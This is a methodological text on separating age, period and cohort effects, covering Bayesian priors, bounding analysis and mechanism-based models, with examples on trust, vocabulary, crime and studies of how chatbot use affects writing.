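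Some smoothing models need a further constraint to return a single answer. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (Jiménez González, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) studies births in Puerto Rico across seven age groups, fifteen five-year periods and 21 cohorts. Its prior favours effects that continue in the direction of the previous two, so it discourages bends but leaves slopes free. The prior can't help choose a point on the solution line, because moving along the line changes only the slopes.

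The model returns a single answer because the researchers added extra constraints. They set the first period effect to zero and held the effects of the 1948–52 and 1953–57 cohorts close to zero. Holding two neighbouring cohorts near the same value is a softer version of Mason's equality constraint. The researchers chose these cohorts because complete fertility data exist for them, but that does not make their effects more likely to be equal.

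The researchers concluded that cohort effects matter more than period effects in Puerto Rico, particularly from women born in 1963–67 onwards, and that fertility policy should therefore consider social and cultural values. A 2024 survey provides some separate support. In it, 85% of mothers aged 40 to 44 planned no more children, and about a quarter of childless women did not want any, so the researchers doubt that women are merely postponing births. But the survey cannot confirm the cohort slope from their model.

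Advocates of Bayesian methods value being able to put expert knowledge into the model and express uncertainty as probabilities. Both are advantages when the prior contains knowledge about the slopes. An AI study could use smoothing to stabilize its estimates for small groups, such as fifteen-year-olds in a single year. If it also reports slopes, it should repeat the analysis with different priors to see how much the slopes change.

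### Defining cohort effects as interactions

Luo and Hodges avoid the solution line in their interaction model by dropping the idea of a separate cohort slope and defining cohort effects only as period changes that differ by age. They estimate the average patterns by age and by period, then examine what remains along each cohort's diagonal.

The sixteen trust percentages can illustrate the calculation. Their overall average is 37.3%. People aged 18 to 22 average 10.6 points below that across the four periods, and all ages together average 2.4 points above it in 1985–89. These two differences predict that 29.2% of 18-to-22-year-olds in 1985–89 would trust others. The actual figure is 27%, or 2.2 points lower. The same group, born around 1967, is also 3.2 points below the prediction at ages 33–37 and 1.9 points below at 48–52. People born around 1952 are above the prediction at all four ages,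 by 1.3 to 4.1 points.

With the full data, Luo and Hodges would first test whether such deviations are larger overall than chance would produce. They would then test each cohort separately and, for each one that stood out, calculate the average deviation and its trend as the cohort ages. When a cohort starts below the prediction, its disadvantage is accumulating if it falls further behind and fading if it catches up.

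Any steady difference between cohorts becomes part of the model's age and period averages. In the original invented trust surveys, the model would show no cohort effect, even if each cohort was half a point less trusting for life than the one born a year earlier. Luo and Hodges acknowledge that their model appears to favour age and period over cohort, but they defend the choice by appealing to Ryder.

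Luo and Hodges's definition of a cohort effect suits studies of chatbots well. ChatGPT became available to people of all ages on the same day, but it may have affected those still learning to write more than everyone else. If it did, their cohorts should depart from the general pattern after 2022, and later surveys could show whether the gap grows or closes. A study of this would need surveys from before 2022 and several measurements of each cohort. Luo and Hodges advise caution with cohorts that appear in only one or two cells of the table, and the youngest cohorts are usually among them.

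Luo and Hodges also warn that average patterns can mislead when age differences change direction over time, and they recommend comparing the cohorts' whole paths in such cases. Trust comes close to being one of these cases. In 1970–74, people aged 48 to 52 were more trusting than those aged 63 to 67, but by 2015–19 the younger age group was less trusting.

### Comparing cohorts' paths

Fosse develops this last approach into a full method, following Ryder's preference for comparing the careers of successive cohorts. The model estimates α + π, π + γ and all the curvature, but not the separate age, period and cohort slopes, so it needs no constraint to choose a point on the solution line.

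A single slope would hide differences in how trust changed across cohorts. Among people born around 1937, trust fell from 48% in their mid-thirties to 43% in their mid-sixties. It barely moved among those born around 1952. Among those born around 1967, it started much lower, at 27%, and rose to 34% by about age fifty, still below the 50% among people of that age in the early 1970s.

Fosse calls the change within a cohort "life-cycle change" and the change between cohorts at the same age "social change". These names can mislead, because the period slope is part of both. According to Bell, Rodgers objected more strongly that such quantities are often meaningless because nobody can know which effects produced them.

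Graphs can mislead in a similar way. Bell plots the same invented health data twice. Health seems to rise with age when he joins points from the same survey year, and to fall when he joins points from the same cohort. A reader who takes the first plot to show the effect of ageing unknowingly assumes that there is no cohort effect, and a reader who takes the second that way assumes that there is no period effect.

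Rodgers's objection applies to explanations more than to descriptions. A school system can compare how well its former pupils write at twenty-five with how well earlier pupils wrote at that age, and use the result without knowing what caused any difference. An AI study could publish such comparisons from its second survey onwards, and later researchers with better evidence about causes could reuse them. The comparisons could not show whether removing chatbots from schools would help.

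Timing can also rule out some explanations. The whole decline in Fosse's trust data happened before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it.

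## Setting limits on the trends from stated assumptions

Researchers can rule out the parts of the solution line that they have reason to think false and report what remains, rather than pick a single point. Fosse and Winship call this *bounding analysis*. It uses stated assumptions about the sign, size or shape of the age, period and cohort effects to limit each slope to a range. For example, assuming that the period slope is not positive is much weaker than assuming that it is exactly zero, and a reader who rejects the weaker assumption can work out how the results change without it.

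The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate α + π, π + γ and the curvatures. Fosse and Winship do this by fitting a model with the period slope set to zero. The zero is only a convenience, because the model's age slope is then α + π and its cohort slope is π + γ.
2. Draw the solution line.
3. State the assumptions, with reasons, and mark the part of the line that satisfies all of them.
4. Read off the lowest and highest value of each slope on that part.
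5. Add the curvatures back to get the lowest and highest age, period and cohort effects.

### Limits on falling trust

In the invented trust surveys, α + π was −0.3 points a year and π + γ was −0.5. A researcher might assume that trust does not fall with age (α is zero or more) and that later cohorts are not more trusting than earlier ones (γ is zero or less).

Since α = −0.3 − π, the age assumption requires π to be −0.3 or lower. Since γ = −0.5 − π, the cohort assumption requires π to be −0.5 or higher. The period slope therefore lies between −0.5 and −0.3, the age slope between 0 and 0.2, and the cohort slope between −0.2 and 0. On the graph, these ranges correspond to the part of the solution line between the account with no cohort trend (C) and the account with no age trend (A).

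This range is narrow enough to be useful. Trust at a given age falls by 0.5 points a year, and at least 0.3 points of that must come from a period effect. A government that worked only on childhood and schooling would not address most of the decline.

The table shows what happens without each assumption.

| Assumptions | Age slope α | Period slope π | Cohort slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 to 0.2 | −0.5 to −0.3 | −0.2 to 0 |
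| Only that trust does not fall with age | 0 or more | −0.3 or less | −0.2 or more |
| Only that later cohorts are not more trusting | 0.2 or less | −0.5 or more | 0 or less |
| Neither | Any value | Any value | Any value |

Without the cohort assumption, the researcher still knows that a period effect is lowering trust by at least 0.3 points a year, but the period decline could be much steeper and partly offset by higher trust in younger cohorts. Without the age assumption, the period slope could be negative, zero or positive. Researchers studying the period effect should therefore put most of their effort into checking the age assumption.

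Other pairs of assumptions are less helpful. If a researcher assumes that α and γ are both zero or more, the cohort assumption already makes α at least 0.2, so the age assumption adds nothing and no slope has limits on both sides. Assuming that α and π are both zero or more contradicts the data, because their sum is negative. This contradiction shows that at least one of the assumptions is false. Models that impose just enough constraints to select one point can't reveal false assumptions in this way.

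A narrow range does not by itself mean the evidence is strong. With the original pair of assumptions, the width of each range equals α − γ, the difference in trust between people a year apart in age in a single survey. If young and old people had the same trust in every survey, the two assumptions would force both α and γ to be zero. The researcher would then get a single answer from assumptions that sound modest, and that answer would be wrong if trust really rose slightly both with age and from cohort to cohort.

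Assumptions can also limit the size of a slope. In the earlier example of American party loyalty, Gelman thought it might make sense to assume no national trend, or a very slight one towards the Republicans. If "very slight" means at most 0.1 percentage points a year, then support for the Democrats rises by between 0 and 0.1 points with each year of age, and by the same amount from each cohort to the next. Limiting one slope to a range always limits the other two to ranges of the same width.

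### Using the bends

A researcher might assume that growing older never lowers trust at any point between 20 and 50. This is stronger than assuming an age slope of zero or more, because the age effect can have such a slope overall and still fall at some ages. The stronger assumption concerns the shape of the age effect, so applying it also requires the curvatures, which the data determine.

Suppose the trust surveys show a slight bend. Compared with a straight line, people aged 30 and 40 score half a point higher, and those aged 20 and 50 score half a point lower. The deviation from the line therefore falls by one point between 40 and 50. The slope α must offset that fall over ten years, so it must be at least 0.1. If the cohort assumption stays the same, α lies between 0.1 and 0.2, π between −0.5 and −0.4, and γ between −0.1 and 0. Each range is half as wide as before.

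Adding the curvature back gives the whole age effect at each end of the range, in points above or below the average.

| Age | Curvature | Age effect if α = 0.1 | Age effect if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| 30 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 40 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| 50 | −0.5 | +1 | +2.5 |

Growing older from 20 to 50 therefore adds between 3 and 6 points of trust, most of it before 40.

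A larger bend could make the assumptions incompatible. With the 5-point bend used earlier to test the intrinsic estimator, α would have to be at least 1 to keep trust from falling at any age. That would make γ at least 0.8, so later cohorts would be more trusting.

Limits based on shape assumptions are sensitive to chance because they depend on the single steepest fall between neighbouring age groups. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error of each average is about 0.8 points, which is more than the half-point bend. Noise also tends to exaggerate the steepest fall, making the limit too strict. Fosse and Winship suggest smoothing the curvatures first. They also recommend bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data to see how much the limits move.

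Their study of prostate cancer shows how much an assumption about the shape of a trend can narrow the limits. They used diagnoses among white and black men aged 40 to 89 in nine areas of the United States between 1973 and 2013. On their scale, the age and period slopes (α + π) summed to 7.34, and the period and cohort slopes (π + γ) summed to 1.47. If they had assumed only that the age slope was zero or more, the period slope could have been anything up to 7.34. They assumed instead that incidence never falls with age between 40 and 85, which required an age slope of at least 8.10. The period slope then had to be negative and the cohort slope positive.

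But the data record diagnoses, so that assumption has to hold for diagnoses. If doctors test men in their eighties less often than men in their seventies, diagnoses could fall with age while the disease does not. The negative period slope could then result from the assumption. Similarly, a study of AI and thinking must make its assumptions about scores on the test it uses, because vocabulary may keep growing at 60 while scores on a timed vocabulary test fall.

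An assumption can also cover only some ages or years. For US homicide arrests among men, Fosse and Winship assumed that the age effect rises until 20–24 and falls afterwards. Under this assumption, the cohort slope could be anywhere between −1.45 and 1.43. They then also assumed that the period effect did not fall steadily from the early 1980s to the early 1990s, when crack cocaine spread. This limited the cohort slope to between −1.46 and −0.72, and they concluded that homicide had fallen mainly because later cohorts committed less of it. Their review article describes this result as essentially a point estimate. That overstates its precision, since one end of the range is twice the other, but the added assumption did rule out a positive slope.

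### Vocabulary and attitudes to working mothers

Fosse and Winship also applied the method to scores on a ten-word vocabulary quiz in the General Social Survey. They used data on 23,824 white men born in the United States and aged 30 or over, most of whom would have finished their education. α + π was −0.122 and π + γ was 0.384, measured on the model's own scale rather than in words per year. The first figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so men born in the same year kept roughly the same score as they aged. The second figure means that men of a given age scored higher in later surveys.

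Their main assumption was that the age slope is not negative. They argued that the quiz measures knowledge that people build up (crystallized ability) rather than reasoning with unfamiliar material (fluid ability). Under this assumption, the period slope is at most −0.122 and the cohort slope is at least 0.506. That would mean later cohorts knew more words, while something about the times was lowering everyone's score.

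Earlier hierarchical studies of verbal ability in effect assumed a flat cohort trend. In these data, a flat cohort trend would require an age slope of −0.506, which would mean that vocabulary shrinks through adult life. Whether to accept that assumption depends almost entirely on how one believes vocabulary changes with age.

Vocabulary may shrink in old age, so Fosse and Winship also tried an assumption about the shape of the age effect, that it rises until 45 but not at every step after that. This put α between −0.031 and 2.755, and so γ between about 0.48 and 3.26. The cohort slope was still positive, but its highest possible value was nearly seven times its lowest.

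To get a stricter upper limit, they used years of education. A model of how education had raised scores gave a cohort slope of 0.888. The sociologist Norval Glenn had argued that more television and less newspaper reading lowered the vocabulary of later cohorts. Since the model left this out, Fosse and Winship treated 0.888 as the highest plausible slope. Together with an age slope of zero or more, this gives:

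| | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.382 |
| Period | −0.504 | −0.122 |
| Cohort | 0.506 | 0.888 |

They concluded that cohort effects dominate. The lower limit on the cohort slope is better supported than the upper limit. The upper limit does not hold if something besides education, such as better health in childhood, raised the scores of later cohorts by more than television lowered them. The result covers only white men.

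Trends in attitudes are harder to set limits on, because no biological process suggests which way attitudes should change with age. In *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, the psychologist Julia Rohrer uses bounding analysis to study attitudes towards working mothers in the German General Social Survey. Rohrer recommends the method mainly because it makes the assumptions explicit.

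Stating assumptions about ageing matters because ageing could plausibly change attitudes in either direction. A woman might become more favourable to working mothers after going back to work herself, or less favourable after finding it exhausting. Suppose that younger Germans approved more in every survey. A reader who assumes that ageing does not lower approval must conclude that later cohorts are more favourable for life, while one who assumes that it does could explain the same gap without any cohort effect. When a study states its assumptions, both readers can find the result that follows from their own view.

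### Internet use among older people in China

Zhang and Ma used a hierarchical model and a bounding analysis to study digital exclusion (not using the internet) among Chinese people aged 45 or over. They fitted the model to three national surveys and calculated bounds for two of them, the China Family Panel Studies and the Chinese General Social Survey.

In the hierarchical model, exclusion rose with age and fell over calendar time, while differences between cohorts were small and inconsistent. The cohort finding was partly a result of the model's design, which treated only the cohort effects as random. Luo and Hodges showed that such a model gives a cohort slope of zero whatever the data.

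To set the bounds, Zhang and Ma assumed that exclusion rises with age, falls over successive periods and is lower in later cohorts. They report that the bounds reproduced the main age and period patterns. But they had assumed the direction of both trends, so the bounds were very unlikely to differ from those patterns.

The assumption about period was probably unnecessary too. In the Family Panel, the hierarchical model estimated that, at age 45, the odds of exclusion rose by about 13% with each year of age, while the period effect lowered them by about 30% a year between 2014 and 2022. The same people were therefore becoming less excluded as they aged, so α + π is negative. If α is zero or more, π must be negative.

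This leaves the same two assumptions as in the trust example, and the hierarchical model's flat cohort trend is at one end of the range they allow. At that end, the age slope and the period decline are both as steep as the assumptions permit. At the other end, the age slope is zero, and people in their eighties are offline more often than people in their fifties mainly because they were born earlier. Zhang and Ma conclude that ageing itself remains a persistent barrier to going online, which the assumptions allow but the bounds do not test.

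The bounding analysis was more informative about cohorts. It suggested an overall advantage for later cohorts, with a sharper fall in exclusion among people born after 1960. It also found that exclusion peaked among people born between 1950 and the mid-1950s, relative to neighbouring cohorts. This peak is curvature, so it does not depend on the assumed signs. Zhang and Ma suggest that famine and the Cultural Revolution disrupted this group's childhood and schooling.

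### Where the assumptions come from

The most serious objection to bounding analysis is that researchers may take their assumptions from studies with the same identification problem. Zhang and Ma, for example, based their cohort assumption partly on research by Matthews and colleagues on older people's internet use in England over ten years. Internet use was spreading among people of all ages in those years, so comparing English cohorts at the same age would have mixed period and cohort effects. The English findings may also not apply to China.

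In the trust example, a researcher who assumes that trust does not fall with age because surveys find older people more trusting is reasoning in a circle, using the same data twice. Those surveys estimate α − γ, which is already known to be 0.2. They are equally consistent with an age slope of −0.3 if later cohorts are much less trusting (γ = −0.5).

Before adopting an assumption, researchers should ask which combination of age, period and cohort slopes the supporting study estimated. Evidence other than survey comparisons can provide better support. For example, Fosse and Winship cite falling testosterone, rising incomes and lasting relationships to support an assumption about how crime changes with age. Retests of the same people also help if they come from places and decades with different period trends. If people gained vocabulary between 30 and 45 both when reading was spreading and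 when it was declining, the gains would be hard to attribute to period effects.

Even well-supported assumptions may be wrong. Fosse and Winship acknowledge that the survey data cannot confirm the assumptions, and that flawed theories will lead to mistaken conclusions. A contradiction can reveal a false assumption, but assumptions that agree with one another may still all be false.

### Ranges too wide for a decision

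A safe assumption may also be too weak to help. Suppose pupils' unaided writing scores rise by 4 points a year as researchers follow them through school. Almost everyone would accept that the age effect is positive at those ages, but that implies only that the period slope is below 4 points a year, which allows for a large improvement or a large decline. Evidence that each additional year of age at school adds between 3 and 5 points would be more useful, because it would put the period slope between −1 and 1 points a year.

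The same difficulty arises with the effect of AI use. In the invented experiments with fifteen-year-olds and twenty-five-year-olds, α + π was 0.1 and π + γ was −0.1. A negative slope meant growing harm. Suppose researchers assume that older users lose no more than younger ones, and that later cohorts lose at least as much as earlier ones.

| | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.2 |
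| Period | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cohort | −0.2 | 0 |

The education ministry was deciding whether to keep an older chatbot, and the decision depended on whether AI was becoming more or less harmful. The range for the period slope includes both possibilities. To tell which is right, the ministry would need to know whether the age slope is above or below 0.1, and nobody has a well-founded view of that.

A wide range is still better than a single number reported without the same uncertainty. Researchers can also use the range to decide what evidence to collect next, which here is the comparison of old and new chatbots described earlier.

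### When nobody knows which sign to expect

Researchers have had decades to form expectations about vocabulary and crime, but only a few years to observe generative AI. Chatbots might lower later cohorts' writing ability by drafting for them, or raise it by giving every child a tutor. A study that assumed either direction would be assuming the answer to its main question.

Researchers can sometimes use assumptions about the years before chatbots to set limits on the period trend, without assuming anything about the direction of AI's influence. The data determine how much the yearly change in the period effect differs between one stretch of years and another, so limits on the earlier change also limit the later one. Suppose researchers assume that before 2022 the period effect changed unaided writing scores by between −0.2 and 0 points a year. If the data show that the yearly change was 0.5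 points lower from 2023 onwards, it must have been between −0.7 and −0.5 points in those years.

As with any search for bends, this requires surveys from before 2022 and a period effect that is the same at every age.

When even the earlier years offer no guide, researchers can report how large one slope would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the trust example, a period effect is lowering trust unless growing older lowers it by at least 0.3 points a year. That would mean a loss of 9 points between ages 20 and 50 because of age alone. Readers can judge whether this is believable without first agreeing on the sign of the age slope. Fosse and Winship consider this kind of sensitivity analysis essentially equivalent to bounding, except that it starts from a definite answer and weakens the assumptions behind it.

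### Probabilities instead of hard limits

Bounds rule out every value outside a range and don't distinguish between the values inside it. Few researchers have beliefs that are so sharply divided. Someone who thinks the age slope for trust is probably about 0.1 would be surprised by 0.19 but hardly more surprised by 0.21, yet an upper bound of 0.2 would allow the first and rule out the second. A Bayesian prior on the slope can represent more gradual beliefs. For example, Fosse and Winship suggest a prior that rules out negative age slopes and makes large positive ones increasingly unlikely.

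In the trust example, suppose a researcher's prior for the age slope is a bell curve centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts about 95% of the probability between 0 and 0.2. The researcher adds no other information about the slopes, and the surveys are large enough to fix α + π at −0.3. The period slope then has a bell curve centred on −0.4, with about 95% of its probability between −0.5 and −0.3. Interviewing another million people would not narrow either curve, because all the information about where the slopes lie on the solution line came from the prior.

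This makes it important to avoid models with other preferences built in. *Bayesian Informative Priors with Yang and Land's Hierarchical Age-Period-Cohort model* (Bell and Jones, 2015) tested whether an informative prior could correct the hierarchical model. Its main simulation used 100 artificial datasets in which the age and cohort slopes were both 0.1 and there was no period trend. Without an informative prior, the model estimated an age slope of about zero, missed the cohort trend and found a period trend that did not exist.

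They then gave the model a prior centred on the correct age slope. With a standard deviation of 0.01, meaning 95% certainty that the slope lies between 0.08 and 0.12, the estimate moved only about halfway to the truth. The estimate was right only when the standard deviation was reduced to 0.001. Bell and Jones conclude that the researcher must be almost certain of the trend in advance. If the prior is correct but vaguer, the preference hidden in the model still pulls the estimate away from the truth.

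They suggest that researchers who are less certain instead fit the model with several strong priors, report all the results and argue from theory for the most plausible one. A study of AI could use one prior from a researcher who expects chatbots to harm writing and another from a researcher who expects them to help. It should show each prior next to its result. Otherwise, readers may attribute a curve's narrowness to the survey data rather than to the prior.

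### Limits taken from the observed data

A different approach tries to derive the limits from observed data. O'Brien (2023), in *Setting bounds on age, period, and cohort effects using observed data*, used estimated homicide arrests in the United States for each year of age from 15 to 64 and each calendar year from 1964 to 2019. O'Brien took the trend in the observed age pattern for each of the 56 calendar years in turn as the assumed trend of the age effect. This gave 56 sets of estimates, and their spread provides the bounds.

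Different cohorts shape the age pattern in different years. People aged 15 to 64 in 1964 were born between 1900 and 1949, while those in 2019 were born between 1955 and 2004, so no cohort appears in both years. If cohort differences push the age pattern up in some years and down in others, the true age trend should lie between the extremes.

That condition may not hold. The age trend within a single year is the age slope minus the slope across the cohorts alive that year. If every cohort is less trusting than the one before, the cohort slope pushes the observed age trend upward every year. In the invented trust surveys, trust rises by 0.2 points per year of age in all three years. O'Brien's method would set α at exactly 0.2 and γ at zero, even if the true cohort slope were −0.5. The method therefore assumes that cohort trends change direction enough over the period covered.

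O'Brien presents the method as one for long series, which studies of AI will not have for decades. Surveys of people aged 15 to 64 in 2023 and 2027 have 46 of their 50 birth years in common. Their age patterns will look much alike, and any bounds based on them will be misleadingly narrow. The method may be more useful for older series on trust or vocabulary, where researchers could use it to check other estimates of the age slope for the years before chatbots arrived.

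### Assumptions for thinking, social contact and trust

The case for assuming a sign varies greatly between outcomes.

| Outcome | Assumption with reasonable support | Assumption to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Does not fall with age between 30 and 45 | People born after 2000 know more words than earlier cohorts |
| Speed on simple mental tasks | Does not rise with age after 70 | The long gains from cohort to cohort are continuing |
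| Unaided writing at school | Does not fall with age | Scores have fallen by period since 2022 |
| Time with friends, loneliness | A limit on size within a settled stage of life | Loneliness rises with age throughout life |
| Trust in other people | No clear sign for age or cohort | People become more trusting as they age |
| Trust in AI | None yet | Younger cohorts will always trust AI more |

Such assumptions are easiest to justify for cognitive ability, provided that researchers treat each ability separately. Medicine and schooling improved greatly over the lifetimes of the older people in Berlin whom Gerstorf and colleagues studied, so it is reasonable to assume that neither the period slope nor the cohort slope was negative. Under that assumption, ageing lowered scores by between 1.2 and 1.8 symbols a year, the figures from the two explanations given earlier.

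The same assumptions would be much riskier for people now in their teens. Test scores among young men had stopped rising in some places before chatbots appeared. Assuming that later cohorts do at least as well as earlier ones would rule out the harm that a study of AI is meant to detect.

For social contact, age mostly reflects leaving school, having children, retiring and losing a partner, some of which increase contact while others reduce it. A limit on the size of the age effect during years when few of these events happen is therefore easier to defend than an assumption that the effect has the same sign throughout life. For instance, researchers might assume that between ages 35 and 45, each additional year of age changes time with friends by no more than six minutes a week in either direction. Since the data determine how the slope of the age effect changes from one age to another, this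 also limits the slope at every other age. Researchers should choose the age range and the limit before seeing the results, and check both against what is known about when people in the country studied have children.

Evidence about trust supports fewer assumptions than the invented example might suggest. In Fosse's analysis of real American data, the period slope would be between −0.677 and −0.192 on the log-odds scale if trust does not fall with age and later cohorts are not more trusting. But much of the case for the age assumption comes from comparing older and younger people at one date. The cohort assumption is also disputable because later cohorts had more education, which might have made them more trusting.

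There is no long data series on trust in AI, and the systems people are asked to trust change every few months. A cautious study would report the two sums and the curvatures, show the whole solution line, and avoid assuming the signs of the trends until there is evidence about why people trust AI or stop trusting it.

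## Measuring the causes behind age, year and birth cohort

Age equals survey year minus birth year, but no exact formula links the causes these three stand for, such as schooling, unemployment and war. Researchers who measure those causes may therefore be able to separate effects that they can't separate using age, survey year and birth year alone.

### Replacing a date with one cause

The oldest version of this idea, the *proxy approach*, replaces age, period or cohort with a single measured cause. Fosse and Winship give several examples. Farkas used the unemployment rate in place of the survey year to study women's employment. Kahn and Mason used the size of each birth cohort to study political alienation, and other researchers have used cohorts' lead exposure or smoking habits.

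Using unemployment in place of the year can give a single answer because unemployment rises and falls. If it had risen by exactly half a point every year, it would be a linear function of the year, and so of age plus birth year, and the identification problem would return.

The approach relies on two strong assumptions. The chosen cause must account for the whole effect, so that calendar years affect women's employment only through unemployment, and neither of the other two variables can affect that cause.

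Chatbot use would be a poor proxy for the survey year. A study that began in 2024 might record only a steady rise in use, which would make the age, period and cohort trends no easier to separate.

### Several causes and a diagram

Winship and Harding (2008), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*, relaxed both assumptions by allowing a variable to act through several causes and two variables to share a cause.

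They adapted the "front-door criterion" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who illustrates it with smoking and cancer. An unmeasured gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so comparing smokers with non-smokers could mislead. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, researchers can estimate how much tar smoking deposits and how much the risk of cancer increases with tar among people who smoke the same amount. Multiplying the two gives the effect of smoking.

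The diagram shows the same idea applied to unaided writing. The assumption is that the survey year affects writing only through the hours people spend using AI and the hours they spend reading.

```
                +---> AI use ----+
survey year ----+                |
                +---> reading ---+
                                 +---> unaided writing score
age -----------------------------+
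                                 |
birth year ----------------------+
```

The method has four steps:

1. Measure everything through which one of the three variables affects the outcome. Here, that means AI use and reading for the survey year.
2. Estimate how much each cause changes from one survey year to the next.
3. Estimate how the score changes with each cause, using a model that includes age and birth year but leaves out the survey year.
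4. Multiply the two links along each path and add up the results. The total is the period effect, and the model in step 3 gives the age and cohort effects.

Researchers need a complete set of causes for only one of the three variables. They can put the other two straight into the model without knowing how either affects writing. But the result is correct only if certain arrows are absent from the true diagram:

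- No arrow runs from the survey year to the score except through AI use or reading.
- Age and birth year do not both affect AI use, or both affect reading. One of them may do so along with the survey year, but if all three do, that cause has an identification problem of its own.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both the score and either AI use or reading.

AI use and reading must also vary among people of the same age and birth year. This condition is met because two classmates of the same age can spend different amounts of time on each.

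Researchers can partly check for a missing cause by adding the survey year back into the model and looking for bends in the trend over time that AI use and reading do not explain. But this check would not detect a missing cause with a straight-line trend, because age and birth year can absorb its effect.

### Americans who felt ignored by officials

Winship and Harding tried the method on 1,705 married white American men aged 29 to 56. In surveys from six presidential election years between 1956 and 1980, the men said whether they agreed that public officials didn't care much what people like them thought.

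A first model used one cause for each variable, with employment for period, church attendance for age and education for cohort. It failed the test for missing causes. A fuller model passed the same test; it also included unemployment, cohort size, the Watergate scandal and whether the president was a Republican. The table compares these two models with three conventional ones. Positive numbers mean more alienation, and an effect of 0.89 would raise the share who agreed from 30% to about 64%.

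| Model | Period: 1976 against 1960 | Cohort: born 1936–39 against 1908–11 | Age: 37–40 against 49–52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several measured causes | 0.89 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| One measured cause for each variable | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| No cohort effect | 0.84 | 0 | 0.13 |
| No period effect | 0 | 1.09 | −0.27 |
| Two survey years set equal | 1.06 | −0.26 | 0.33 |

In the fuller model, later cohorts were less alienated, mainly because they had more education. Kahn and Mason had rejected a similar cohort result because they knew of no reason why the oldest cohorts should be the most alienated, but the fuller model provided one by measuring education.

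The explanation of the period effect is weaker. Watergate accounts for 0.49 of the 0.89 and the president's party for 0.36, but the Watergate variable only separates the 1976 and 1980 surveys from the earlier ones. It would therefore also capture anything else that changed between 1968 and 1976, such as the end of the Vietnam War. The party variable is wrong for 1976, when Gerald Ford was president, because it marks only 1956 and 1960 as years with a Republican president. The model still passed its tests because they show only whether the variables account for the differences between surveys, not whether each variable measures what it is named for.

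### When half of the period effect is missing

A missing cause can create a generational difference that does not exist. Suppose that each year of age adds 0.3 points to unaided writing scores and that birth year has no effect of its own. Two things change over time:

- People use AI for half an hour a week more each year, and each weekly hour lowers their score by 0.4 points. This path lowers scores by 0.2 points a year.
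- People read for 0.2 hours a week less each year, and each weekly hour of reading is worth one point. This path also lowers scores by 0.2 points a year.

The full period slope is therefore −0.4. A researcher who measures AI use but not reading will find only half of it, assuming that AI users read as much as other people of the same age in the same year. The missing part is −0.2 × year, and since year = age + birth year, the model adds −0.2 to both the age slope and the cohort slope.

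| | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, and the estimate with both causes measured | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Estimate with only AI use measured | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The researcher would wrongly conclude that people born in 2010 will score 4 points lower in writing throughout their lives than people born in 1990. A school system might then look for something wrong with the younger generation, even though people of every age have been reading less. The check for bends would miss this decline in reading because it follows a straight line.

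Poor measurement of AI use has a similar effect. If errors in people's answers halved the estimated harm per hour of AI use, the AI path would shrink to −0.1, and the missing −0.1 would also go into the age and cohort slopes.

Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*, tested such problems in simulations of deaths from cardiovascular disease. They created data on 100,000 people aged 40 to 95 between 1990 and 2015, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. Age produced 70% of the combined effect, period 20% and cohort 10%. The period effect ran through body mass index (BMI), smoking, statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), and a fourth cause, which stood for everything researchers might fail to measure and carried about 40% of the period effect.

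Leaving it out made the period decline in deaths look too small and the age and cohort estimates too low. The relative error was largest for cohort, where a weak downward trend turned into a strong one. Leaving out BMI had the opposite effect, because rising BMI increased deaths while the other three causes reduced them. Errors from omitted causes can therefore partly cancel out, and adding only one of the missing causes can make the estimates worse.

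In another scenario, age also affected BMI and cohort also affected smoking. When the model left out these links, it overestimated the age effect and, to a lesser extent, misestimated the cohort effect.

The last scenario included a gene that raised BMI, smoking and the risk of death. Ignoring it distorted all three estimates. In these simulations, keeping BMI and smoking in the model without accounting for the gene caused more error than dropping them would have.

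Motivation could be a confounder in research on AI, as the gene was in the earlier example. If motivated pupils write better and use chatbots less, AI will look more harmful than it is. The link between motivation and a given amount of use may also change over time. Two hours a week might be typical of an unmotivated pupil in 2023 but of a motivated one in 2030, when most classmates use AI for six hours. Among pupils with equal AI use, those observed later would then be more motivated, which would push the estimated age and cohort slopes upwards.

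Bijlsma and colleagues also extended the method to models in which researchers cannot simply multiply the links, such as many models of yes-or-no outcomes. They estimate the links from real data, then use them to simulate people whose age, survey year and birth year vary independently, including impossible people such as a forty-year-old in 2026 who was born in 2010. An ordinary model can separate the three effects in the simulated data. The method still needs a complete set of causes, because the simulation relies on the links estimated from real data.

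### Which version works for writing and AI

Bijlsma and colleagues suggest six questions for choosing the variable whose causes researchers should measure. The answers below are for the survey year in a study of pupils' unaided writing.

| Question | Answer for the survey year |
|---|---|
| Is its effect weaker than those of the other two? | Unknown, and possibly not |
| Do the data include causes through which it acts? | Perhaps AI use and reading |
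| How good are the measurements? | Poor, if pupils hide forbidden AI use |
| Do they cover every path to the outcome? | Probably not, since phones and teaching also changed |
| Do age or birth year also affect these causes? | Yes, probably both affect AI use |
| Does anything else affect both the causes and the outcome? | Yes, including motivation and family income |

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that by 2025 most applicants had submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, despite explicit bans, and that AI use improved the essays' overall quality. Submitted work is therefore a poor measure of unaided writing, and pupils who break these bans may not admit it in a survey.

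The fifth answer rules out the simplest versions of the method. Pupils' AI use may itself reflect age, period and cohort effects, as in the earlier homework example, so it has its own solution line. Researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the rise in use is a period effect, which they need to know for step 2.

Researchers could also measure what leads people to use AI, such as whether they have homework, what the tools cost and how old they were when chatbots appeared. This would help only if those measurements met the same conditions.

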